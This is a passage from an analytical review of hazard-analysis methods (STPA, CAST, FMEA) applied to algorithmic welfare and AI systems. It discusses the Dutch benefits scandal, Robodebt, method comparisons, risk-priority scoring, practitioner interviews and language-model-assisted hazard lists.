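De Troya and colleagues list "inability to contest decision" as a loss in its own right, whereas most analysts would treat an appeal as a safeguard against wrongful refusals. The difference matters when the refusal is correct. Suppose the man is ineligible, but his letter gives no reasons and nobody at the city can tell him which rule he failed. He has not missed out on money he was entitled to, but he has lost the chance to question a decision about his income. This counts as a loss in the analysis even though Avola's result was correct.

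The analysis therefore protects a part of accountability, and this protection matters more as tools improve. If appeals only served to catch errors, a city with very few errors could argue that they were no longer worth the cost. That argument fails if stakeholders find having no appeal unacceptable in itself. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) analyses the two national agencies that run much of Dutch social security. It similarly lists a citizen being unable to exercise their rights as one of its six losses.

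People want to be heard when an office cuts off their income, even if they turn out to be wrong, so not being heard is a loss in itself. Zhou and Chen's list confused a means with an end when it counted missing documentation as a loss, because hardly anyone wants documentation for its own sake.

The more serious problem is that the loss is too easy to avoid. A city could let citizens contest every decision but return each complaint to the caseworker who made the decision, with no independent review and no change to any outcome. A stricter version of the loss would be that a refused applicant cannot get a review from an independent person with the power to change the decision before the next rent payment is due. Analysts could then derive constraints on who handles complaints and how fast.

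### Whether opacity is a hazard

The study lists "opaque decision logic" as a hazard that leads to the denial of benefits. Leveson and Thomas's rule is that causes do not belong on the list of hazards, so the hazard should be that the city has refused an eligible person. Opaque logic is one reason the caseworker might not notice the mistake, so it belongs with the loss scenarios in the fourth step. De Troya and colleagues call it a system hazard because it affects caseworkers, citizens and ombudsmen, but a cause can also affect several parties.

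Their choice is easier to defend for the other loss, being unable to contest a decision. "The city has issued a decision that it cannot explain" is a good hazard for that loss, because the city can prevent it and it leads to the loss as soon as the applicant wants to object. Opacity can therefore be a cause in relation to one loss and almost a hazard in relation to another.

The classification matters because analysts turn each hazard into a constraint. The city could meet the constraint "The decision logic must not be opaque" by publishing Avola's rules, but the man whose old job is still in the database would get the same refusal. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a model that a major Dutch city once used to detect welfare fraud. The paper identifies five types of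 hazard and concludes that several major ones would have remained even if people had been able to interpret the model.

Other welfare studies have the same difficulty. In *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, a master's thesis on the childcare benefits scandal, Enbergs (2024) quotes the rule against component-level causes and then lists "opaque risk model structures" among the sub-hazards. Segeren and colleagues include the hazard that algorithmic systems use "flawed logic", but inverting it yields only the advice not to use flawed logic. They left specific constraints out of their study and attributed the difficulty of writing them to the type of system and the study's broad scope. The vagueness of the hazards probably added to that difficulty.

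### A tick in a box

Dobbe's earlier discussion of the childcare benefits scandal did not include an STPA, but Enbergs's thesis does. The thesis examines the database in which the Dutch tax authority recorded suspicions of fraud. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) describes three ways control broke down.

Several divisions entered and changed records under different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered a suspicion or acted on it. The authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authority used data from the same list to train and test those models. Being on the list therefore led to more checks, which made a finding of fraud more likely, whether or not it was correct. People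 stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

The third breakdown concerned a box marked "1x1". Caseworkers ticked it to show that a person's case should be assessed individually. Staff at the national debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud, and refused a personal payment plan to anyone whose box was ticked. According to Enbergs, the centre had no direct access to the database and worked from lists. As with the speed sensors on the sliding train, the controller received a correct signal but had the wrong process model. An inquiry that stopped at the debt collectors would miss whoever sent the lists without explaining the mark, and the managers who attached such a severe penalty to it.

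Enbergs chose STPA over CAST because the aim was to design safeguards for future systems and auditors had already examined the scandal. Because the analysis was done in hindsight, the thesis shows that STPA can organise the known failures, but not that officials using it in 2013 would have foreseen them.

Its boundary also excludes some of the people most responsible for the harm. Enbergs treats laws and political decisions as part of the environment because the designers of a database cannot change them. Yet the thesis reports that the Council of State, which hears appeals in administrative cases, had let the tax authority reclaim an entire benefit when the amount paid did not match the family's entitlement. A small mistake could therefore become a ruinous debt. An analysis meant for a parliamentary inquiry would have to include the court and lawmakers within its boundary, as the Avola map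 includes parliament.

Enbergs mainly proposes writing down the assumptions behind each safeguard and watching for signs that they no longer hold. One such assumption would be that every office reads the "1x1" mark the same way, which the tax authority could have tested by asking the collectors. Workshop participants assessed the proposal, but no agency has yet shown that it reduces harm.

### Citizens who control nothing

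Public registers rest partly on the hope that citizens will keep watch on their government. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve Dutch professionals from ten public organisations that use or supervise machine learning. Some described citizens as controllers. Delfos and colleagues consider this unrealistic because citizens cannot see the risks, do not understand the systems and have too few means to act. An arrow from "citizen" to "city" on a control diagram may therefore represent a control that hardly any citizens can use.

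The interviews also suggest why public bodies disclose so little. One professional said that those who try hard to be transparent get punished most, and another described organisations doing everything they could to avoid openness requirements. This is a reason to give detailed records to an ombudsman or a supervisor even when a city hesitates to publish them. But these recipients also need legal powers. When Segeren and colleagues did their research, Dutch law did not require public bodies to register their algorithms, and the new national coordinator of algorithm supervision had no formal powers.

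Delfos and colleagues also note that the professionals did not mention topics such as explicit safety constraints, control structures and the drift towards higher risk. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the interviewers asked only broad questions about risks and ways to reduce them. However, the Avola assessment is consistent with neglect, since a city without an error figure cannot check its errors against any limit.

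Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients, would be a good subject for CAST, but no STAMP analysis of it seems to exist. Clarke's sociotechnical case study is probably the closest. Like Avola, Robodebt relied on fixed rules. It commonly spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would give her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings and to owe money.

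The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the system "extremely rigid" and wanted people to know when a decision about them is automated and how to challenge it, according to the iTnews article *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. In STPA terms, a challenge is also feedback to the agency. If the woman does not owe the debt but pays because she cannot work out how to object, the agency's records show a debt raised and recovered, just as they would if she had owed it.

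## Comparisons between methods and between analysts

An agency that wants to look for harms before it launches an AI system has to choose a method. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has found more than the older methods in every comparison and took much less time and money. They also report that in some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of an accident that nobody had told the analysts about.

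Their handbook supports all this with a footnote citing presentations at MIT workshops. The claim covers every comparison, so one counterexample would refute it.

### FMEA and STPA on the same image generator

The most relevant comparison for AI concerns the text-to-image generator from the storyboarding case. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, carried out an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages, without changing either method to suit social harms:

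| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

For the training data, the FMEA covered six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive records, adult images and non-English text. The analysts asked how each filter could remove too little, remove too much, stop working or do something unintended. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, and the other ten concerned image quality or how well images matched their prompts. Rismani and colleagues give no comparable breakdown for STPA, but they link each of its 22 unsafe control actions to at least one of three hazards: poor image-text pairs, harmful content and a lack of diversity.

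Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove other languages may also remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. The researchers had not seen this problem widely discussed. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the generator could fail to recognise the vocabulary of artists from those groups.

Only the STPA revealed problems between teams, such as one team sending its ethical and legal requirements to the product team too late. At the next stage, the product team adjusts the model without seeing what the other team's image filter blocks, so it may set the wrong limits on what the model can generate.

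FMEA could also produce such findings if an analyst listed "send the filtering requirements" as a step and asked how it might go wrong. But the analysts listed only the filtering steps, and the worksheet did not prompt them to add the teams. STPA required them to name a controller for each control action and ask whether the action could come too late. For accountability, finding the late requirements is probably more useful than finding several more filter errors.

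The FMEA was more specific than the STPA in places. One of its failure modes is a prompt filter that works for English but not for Arabic written in Latin letters. The published STPA entries describe the filter's threshold only as inappropriate or out of date, which might cover the same problem but would not lead an engineer to test for it.

### Why the counts do not settle the matter

The totals are equal by coincidence, because both analyses were partial. The FMEA of the artist's work covered three of its seven steps, and the STPA of the training data covered four of six control actions. Rismani and colleagues call the results proof-of-concept examples and do not use the counts to judge which method is better.

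The same person also led all six analyses, with comments from three co-authors. Someone who has already thought of the missing English words in an FMEA is very likely to think of them again in an STPA. The overlap between the two lists is therefore weak evidence of what separate teams would have found.

The two columns also contain counts of different things. A failure mode is a way for a step to go wrong, while an unsafe control action is something a controller does or fails to do in a particular context. An analyst can split either into smaller entries. For example, "the filter removes too much" could be one failure mode or three, for slang, place names and foreign names.

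Readers cannot count the entries themselves either, because the appendix's list for the second stage contains eight of the 16 unsafe control actions, and the list headed "data processing" repeats the same eight.

### Comparisons in physical safety

Engineers have compared the methods more often on machinery, and one of these studies provides the counterexample. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) examined a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One analyst found 22 hazards using STPA. Another, who had not seen those results, found 21 using FMEA, including eight that were missing from the STPA results.

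The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry and the STPA analyst had five years in research, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The analyst, rather than STPA, may have been at fault, but the same defence could be made for every FMEA that did worse in such a comparison. Sulaman and colleagues did find that the STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors such as a delayed signal, and they concluded that the methods complemented each other.

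The study's count of shared hazards also depends on which analyst's list is used. Its summary gives 13 shared hazards and nine that only the STPA analyst found, but in the table that matches the two lists, 11 STPA hazards have no partner. The figures differ because two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards.

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) supports the claim that STPA can recover what older methods found. The study analysed a backup system for cooling spent fuel at Loviisa, a Finnish nuclear plant. The plant's FMEA listed 40 failure modes in 27 components, and its separate human-error analysis listed four operator mistakes. The STPA recovered all 40 failure modes. It also found scenarios similar to the four mistakes and described them in more detail. Koivisto still judged that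 STPA offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". Nuclear experts found the control diagram the most useful part, because it combined many documents into one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss.

The additional hazards a method finds may also be unimportant. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, describes an STPA of a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada that revealed more hazards and causes than an earlier FMEA, though none of the additions was particularly significant. In another comparison, an STPA of an unmanned cargo spacecraft by Japan's space agency and MIT included every cause in the existing fault tree and added others, such as delayed commands and feedback.

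The most impressive result in the review comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation. Several teams analysed a real reactor design with different methods, and only STPA revealed a scenario for an accident that had already happened on that design, which the analysts did not know about. This is better evidence than a long list of findings, because the accident shows that the scenario was real. But Teikari takes the account from *An STPA Primer*, by Leveson and Thomas, and it tests the methods against only one accident. Teikari also notes that STPA had rarely been applied without a direct contribution from Leveson or her students.

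### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015) is the best-controlled comparison. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 engineering students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven, which analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once, so no method was always paired with a better group or an easier system. The students had two hours of training in each method before using it to write safety requirements for the software.

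| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of the correct answers that someone finds. They calculated it without a list of correct answers, by dividing the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three, which is why the column adds up to 1. Longer lists score higher on this measure. If each method produced ten requirements, each would score 0.33. If the STPA group then split every requirement in two without adding anything new, its score would rise to 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50.

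The second column is harder to inflate because it counts distinct types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. STPA and FMEA were close by this count. Each average also comes from only three group reports, one for each system, so the experiment is much smaller than you would expect from 21 participants.

The times contradict the claim that STPA takes much less effort than FMEA, at least for beginners. STPA's share of the requirements was about 36% larger than FMEA's, but the work took 23% longer, so STPA's advantage per minute was about 10%.

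These studies suggest that STPA often leads analysts to more causes, particularly those involving delays and communication, but does not reliably include everything an FMEA would. This evidence from physical systems is a reason to try STPA on a benefits tool, where many problems lie in communication between offices. It does not show how well STPA finds unfair refusals, because none of the students or engineers was looking for them.

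### Whether analysts agree

Agreement between analysts matters for accountability in a way that it doesn't for ordinary design work, because it helps show whether missing a hazard was careless. Suppose a lender's hazard analysis never mentions that a vendor's update could change its approval rates, and a court asks whether the lender was careless. The omission looks like negligence, or perhaps a deliberate choice, if nearly every competent analyst would have found this hazard, but it proves little if half of them would have missed it.

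In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested the systems methods STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They measured reliability by whether the same person identified the same risks on two occasions, and validity by how well the results matched a reference analysis. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

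Such tests sort the possible risks into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. In a companion study, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, summarise the four counts with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing:

(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

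In an invented case, the experts chose 40 of 100 possible risks. An analyst lists 30, including 20 of the experts' 40. That makes 20 hits, 10 false alarms, 20 misses and 50 correct rejections. The score is (1,000 − 200) ÷ √(30 × 40 × 60 × 70), or about 0.36. Two-thirds of the analyst's entries are right, which seems fairly competent, but the list omits half of the experts' risks.

Two analysts are less likely to agree with each other than one analyst is to repeat their own results, because two analysts differ in training, knowledge and interests, as well as in whatever makes one person's answers vary from week to week. If individuals do not repeat their own results well, there is little reason to expect different analysts to agree better.

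In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found that none of the three methods they tested, CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet, reached satisfactory validity when compared with an expert analysis. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, they found no meaningful difference between the three in how consistently people repeated their own analyses. An inquiry that relies on one investigator's CAST analysis should therefore have a second investigator repeat it independently.

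Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* found that individuals performed poorly with Net-HARMS, but that validity improved significantly when everyone's results were combined. Pooling helps because one analyst can find a hazard that another misses. If each analyst has a 40% chance of finding a given hazard and they work independently, three analysts together have a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance. The gain is smaller when all three have the same background, because they tend to miss the same things. For example, three engineers may all overlook that an applicant without a printer cannot submit an appeal form.

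Dallat and Salmon also asked experts to re-examine the "false alarms", and some appeared to be credible risks that the reference analysis had left out. A low validity score is therefore weaker evidence of a poor analysis, because risks the experts missed are counted as the analyst's errors. The problem is probably worse for social harms. A claimant who lists "the office calls my employer to check my hours" may have identified a serious breach of privacy that no safety engineer would include in a reference list.

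### Ranking social harms

Analysts who finish an STPA with 22 unsafe control actions still have to decide which to address first. As Koivisto observes, the method treats every scenario as equally important, which is a problem for a system already in operation, where the owner probably cannot fix everything. Engineers can sometimes estimate from maintenance records how often a valve sticks, but a lender has no comparable record of the good applicants it refused.

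Ranking findings by the losses they lead to can't separate findings that lead to the same losses. In the text-to-image study, late filtering requirements lead to all three hazards for the training data, and through them to all six losses. Every hazard at all three stages leads to loss of reputation, so if the company ranked that loss first, all 47 unsafe control actions would tie.

FMEA does produce a ranking, but it multiplies scores that show only an order. Suppose a welfare office scores two failures, with invented figures:

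| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software stops an eligible family's benefit | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| A refusal letter leaves out the reason | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |

The tie depends on treating a severity of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 4, which nobody measured. The team agreed only that losing the benefit is worse than receiving a poor letter. Without learning anything new about the families or the software, they could have rated the lost benefit a 9, which would give it an RPN of 162 and rank it first, or a 7, which would give it an RPN of 126 and rank the letter first.

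The other two scores cause particular trouble for social harms. Occurrence is a single number for everybody, so it can hide who suffers the harm. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 applicants, a rate of 1%. The errors could be spread evenly across groups, or 55 could fall on a minority of 1,000 people, a rate of 5.5%, compared with 0.5% for the other 9,000. Both cases get the same occurrence score, although the second may be unlawful discrimination.

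The detection score depends on who is supposed to notice the error. The family knows at once that its money has stopped, so the score from its side might be 1, giving an RPN of 8 × 3 × 1 = 24. The office may never learn that the decision was wrong, so the score from its side might be 10, giving 240. A team should score detection from the side of the office, or of whoever can reverse the decision, because the family's knowledge does not restore the payment.

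Even specialists can get the detection score backwards. Sulaman and colleagues describe a scale on which 5 means that existing checks will very probably detect the cause, so a failure the checks would catch ranks as five times riskier than an otherwise identical one they would miss.

Rismani and colleagues scored their image-generator failures on scales from the car industry. Three of the results concern the filter for sensitive data:

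| Failure | Severity | RPN |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes only some of the sensitive data | 9 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data, so the dataset is too small | 8 | 112 |
| Nobody filters the sensitive data at all | 10 | 80 |

A team working down this list would enlarge its dataset before checking that someone had filtered out private records. The order reflects the analysts' judgment that filtering was less likely to be omitted entirely than to be overdone. Nobody asked people whose medical photographs turn up in generated images to score the severity, and they would be unlikely to accept this order.

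Some researchers have tried to add a ranking to STPA. Koivisto mentions a Finnish project that attaches risk priority numbers to its results, which reintroduces the arithmetic described above. *A System Theoretic Approach* (2021), an MIT thesis on the US Defense Department's risk matrix, replaces probability with a measure of how effective the mitigations are. This suits social harms better because a team can examine a safeguard even when it has no figures for the harm. The team still needs evidence that the safeguard works. If a welfare office counts review by a caseworker as an effective mitigation without checking how often caseworkers overrule the software, the harm will receive a low rank whether or not the review works.

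For decisions about people, it seems better to keep the scores separate. The team could report how badly each failure affects a person, how many people it affects in each group, and whether those people can get the decision reversed in time. Managers would then have to choose openly between a rare, severe failure and a common, minor one, and a regulator could ask them to defend the choice.

### What a proper test would need

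A fair test on AI harms would use several systems whose harms are on record but unknown to the analysts. The Dutch benefits scandal is too famous for this, but less publicised cases from ombudsmen or internal complaint files would work. The analysts would receive only documents that existed before launch, with the names removed, and the organisers would keep the record of harm sealed until the analyses were finished.

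They would then randomly assign separate teams to use STPA, FMEA or a plain list of common harms, with equal training and time. Without the plain list, nobody could tell whether a good result came from STPA's control structure or from a catalogue of harms like the one Mindermann and colleagues used. The University of Queensland's *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* assessed four methods, including STPA and a version of FMEA, on three mining cases. It examined both which methods worked and which ones users accepted, and a test on AI should do the same.

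The teams are the main expense. Suppose that teams using the same method typically differ by 15 percentage points in the share of harms they find. It would then take about 36 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two methods at the usual 5% significance level. For a 20-point difference, nine or ten per method would be enough. The Stuttgart experiment had three reports per method, so a realistic first test should be designed to detect only large differences.

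Judges who do not know which method each team used would rewrite every finding in the same form, stating who does or fails to do what, in which circumstances, and who suffers which loss, so that a team could not gain by splitting one finding into several entries. They would compare the findings with the sealed record, then show the unmatched ones to caseworkers, applicants and other people who know the system before calling any of them false alarms. They should report results for privacy, access and unequal treatment separately, because a method could have a good average and still miss nearly every privacy breach.

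Several teams should apply each method to every system, so that the organisers can measure agreement between analysts. Some teams should analyse the same system again a few months later, to show how well analysts agree with their own earlier work. For accountability, the judges should also record whether each correct finding names someone who had the power to prevent the harm. A finding such as "the model may be biased" might match the sealed record, but it would not tell an ombudsman whom to question.

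## What practitioners say, what an analysis costs and how language models help

Companies could learn from a fair test which method finds more harms, but they must also be willing to spend staff time using it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, by Rismani and colleagues, reports what 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning thought of FMEA and STPA. They came from six companies, most of them large multinationals, and were interviewed between June and August 2022.

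Most interviews lasted about an hour. After asking about current practice, the interviewer spent about five minutes explaining one method and ten minutes discussing it, then did the same with the other. The interviewer used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then talked through how they would apply each method to a system they had already assessed.

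### First impressions of FMEA and STPA

Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work useful structure. They were choosing methods case by case and had no shared definition of social risk. One product manager said that sociologists think about harms while engineers think about failures. Many participants liked that STPA starts from stakeholders, values and losses. One manager thought a control structure would keep the search for risks from expanding endlessly.

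Some participants doubted that they could draw meaningful boundaries, for example around ecological harm. An ethicist warned that the diagrams replace social life with inadequate proxies, so analysts also need people who know what the diagrams leave out. Participants pointed out that FMEA doesn't prompt anyone to think about how people use a system, and that a large model has no separate functions to list. They also wondered how either method would work for a model with many uses or none yet defined.

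Participants asked whether a team using FMEA should consider a failure's effect on the company, on users or on society when scoring it. This question matters particularly for accountability. A wrongly refused loan might score 2 for severity for the lender and 8 for the applicant. Participants wanted guidance on how far to protect each party.

Five minutes is enough to learn whether people find an idea sensible and what obstacles they expect, because they know their own companies well, but not whether using it would help them find more harms. The interviews also left too little time to discuss loss scenarios. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers. Most of the others were researchers, advisers and managers who already worked on these risks, so their enthusiasm is little evidence that product teams, who would have to change their plans, would share it.

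### Launches, ownership and skills

Participants expected resistance from product and research teams. Companies reward product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers. One ethics analyst said the work brings in no revenue and sometimes delays a launch. Where ethics review is optional, a team in a hurry can skip it.

Ownership was often unclear too. A product manager could not say whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. People who assess a component may have no power to act on what they find. A programme manager described teams that make these decisions without guidance, and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" An STPA would record who controls each dataset, but a team has little reason to volunteer as controller of one that nobody owns.

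A lack of skills was another obstacle. One product manager said that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants were less familiar with STPA than with FMEA, and wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it.

Google has since taught STPA to its software staff, as *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes. Drawing a control structure often revealed missing feedback, because developers usually design commands carefully but spend less time on feedback. People struggled to choose the right level of detail for the diagram, even in a two-day workshop. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company's engineers describe adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

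Google's example shows that a software company will invest in STPA even when there is no danger of physical injury. Google used to concentrate on making systems behave as designed, and now also asks whether the design is right, according to a USENIX article on its reliability engineering. But Google loses money and customers when it has an outage, so it has a stronger reason to invest than a lender has to look for applicants it wrongly refused.

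Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, approached 37 people and report eight shorter interviews, mostly with people in industry or consulting. Two participants asked to see the questions first to get approval to speak. Martelaro and colleagues suspect that many people were reluctant to talk because discussing known risks can create liability. Their interviews also suggest that organisations avoid looking for hazards for the same reason. This supports the earlier legal argument that the liability a written hazard list can create discourages companies from making one, although eight interviews cannot show how common this is.

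Only one of the eight participants described a formal, tracked process. That person's company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it, so the team used spreadsheets. Another participant's team left a designer out of its hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer may well know best how users misunderstand a product. A consultant's client struggled to train its staff in STPA.

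One company paid employees a bonus if they had reported a possible failure and it later occurred. This encourages people to write hazards down, but an employee who reports a hazard and gets it fixed receives nothing. A better scheme would also pay for reports of hazards that the company then removes.

Regulation does not remove all these obstacles. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* reports that hospitals still use such methods unevenly, even though regulators and policymakers expect their use, and mentions limits on time, staff and expertise.

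### Hours spent, and hours left out

The text-to-image study recorded how long its analysis took, but few published analyses do. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, timed an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British hospital. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) is a presentation on a programme that selects training materials about generative AI. It describes two facilitators meeting with the programme's owner for about an hour a week over four months.

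| Analysis | Staff time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA or STPA of one stage of a text-to-image product (Rismani and colleagues) | 10–12 hours | 9 to 22 findings |
| FMEA of lung radiotherapy (Gilmore and Rowbottom) | 29.5 hours | 36 failure modes |
| STPA of a training programme (*STPA for Program Management*) | About 50 hours | An analysis that its presenters call accurate but not exhaustive |
| FMEA of radiosurgery (cited by Gilmore and Rowbottom) | 258 hours | 409 failure modes |

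The two hospital analyses took 49 and 38 minutes per failure mode, so most of the difference in their total time comes from how finely each team divided the process. STPA can also take much longer than the table suggests. For example, the prescription-score team had seven people and two weeks for two of its seven control loops.

The 10 to 12 hours for the image generator exclude most of the time spent listening to people. Before the analysis, the researchers held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists and eight one-hour interviews with developers and evaluators. If every artist attended all three workshops, the participants gave 75.5 hours, compared with the 60 to 72 hours the lead author spent on all six analyses. The figures also exclude recruiting the participants, running the sessions, the co-authors' comments and fixing any problems. A company that wants to save time may cut the conversations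 first, because the analysis tables will look just as full without them.

At the British hospital, one facilitator did nearly half the work and drew up the first list partly from earlier risk assessments. A team analysing a new AI tool would have no such list to start from. Gilmore and Rowbottom compared the FMEA with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years and found that the team had not predicted 13 of them. Six of these were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and one was a failure to tell a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. Most of the missed incidents were problems of access and information, which are also among the main harms of a benefits or insurance tool.

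A single analysis costs a large organisation little. At an assumed $100 an hour, 30 hours of work costs $3,000. Repeating the analysis is harder. If a vendor updates its model every month, twelve analyses take 360 hours a year, or nine full-time weeks. One person Martelaro and colleagues interviewed complained that a team has to start again as soon as it finishes its review. Analysts can save time by rechecking only the parts that an update affects, but they need records that connect each hazard to a part of the system. Another interviewee found it difficult to make those connections in spreadsheets.

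### Twenty stakeholders and 1,159 hazards

Researchers have proposed using language models to reduce this work since at least 2023, when *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* presented a case study of STPA with ChatGPT. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) apply the idea to an app that recommends hiking trails. The app looks up trail information and writes replies to requests, such as one for trails that allow dogs. The researchers chose this app because few developers would think it needed a hazard analysis.

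Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o at each stage and left the choices to people:

| Stage | What the model generated | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders and losses | 20 stakeholders and 145 losses | Which stakeholders to analyse |
| Hazards | 1,159 hazards, then help in merging them into 50 | How broad each merged hazard should be, and which three to take further |
| Controls | 10 to 15 ideas for each hazard | Which ideas to adopt, change or combine |
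| Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios | Ways that changing the model or its instructions could go wrong | Whether to revise the controls |

Generating the list of hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The first design had a dashboard for monitoring the app, but nobody was required to look at it. The most useful result came at the end, when the analysis led the researchers to add automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a named person to check with the operator every month. That person could later explain why a problem went unnoticed.

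The hazard list is less convincing. One of the 50 hazards is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing remedy rather than a hazard. Another is that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. This combines damage to nature with danger to hikers, and the two probably need different controls. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of this hazard without the analysis, yet they chose three others to analyse further: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and users' inability to withdraw consent.

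They judged the results themselves, on this one example, and did not compare them to an expert's analysis or ask other developers to try the process. The example shows that a model can produce a large first draft with little effort, but not that the draft is good or saves time overall. Reading 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours, which is longer than one of the handmade text-to-image analyses took.

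### Model-written findings beside expert ones

Later studies compare the models' work with that of experts. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models could add anything to two FMEAs that experts had already completed on radiotherapy planning software. One FMEA listed 68 failure modes, and a broader one listed 290.

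The models suggested 190 failure modes. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and 67 as duplicates, and kept 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed. Only three of these had an RPN above 125, the level the team treated as high risk:

- Staff skip a quality check because they assume that the software or a colleague has done it (360).
- Each person silently leaves responsibility to someone else (256).
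- Nobody has the job of checking the outlines the software draws on the scan (192).

The three highest-ranked risks all concern accountability. The fourth, with a risk priority number (RPN) of 105, was biased output for specific ethnic groups. So the language models were useful for the kinds of problem that analysts of physical danger may overlook. Two groups of users in South Africa found the accountability risks plausible, although they already had safeguards against them.

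The comparison has an important gap because the models were used after the experts had finished, and no second group of people was asked to look for anything new. Fresh experts might also have added dozens of failure modes. The first of the three is close to one in an earlier FMEA, though Nair and colleagues argue that it has a different cause. The team also rejected the suggestion "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions", which is too vague for an FMEA worksheet but which someone investigating an accident would want to know about.

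The models were poor at ranking. They gave the 79 failures an average severity of 7.3, compared with the experts' 4.1, and rated them harder to detect. Their average RPN was 110, against the experts' 36. A hospital that relied on the models' scores would probably have treated many more failures as urgent, leaving less time for the three that the experts considered serious.

Other studies have also found the models' ideas promising. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on tasks from real STPAs done by engineers and researchers. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes work in which ChatGPT found failure modes that human analysts had missed, with experts still responsible for priorities and validation.

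However, a document from a language model can sound convincing and be poor in quality. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems-engineering documents from three models with an expert benchmark. It closely examined only the set that an automatic measure of text similarity rated highest, and still found three recurring kinds of failure.

Results also depend heavily on the model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran the same STPA tool with models from five suppliers on a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many of the extra entries were useful. Newer models would probably write better drafts, but users would still need to check those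 drafts.

### Who owns a generated list

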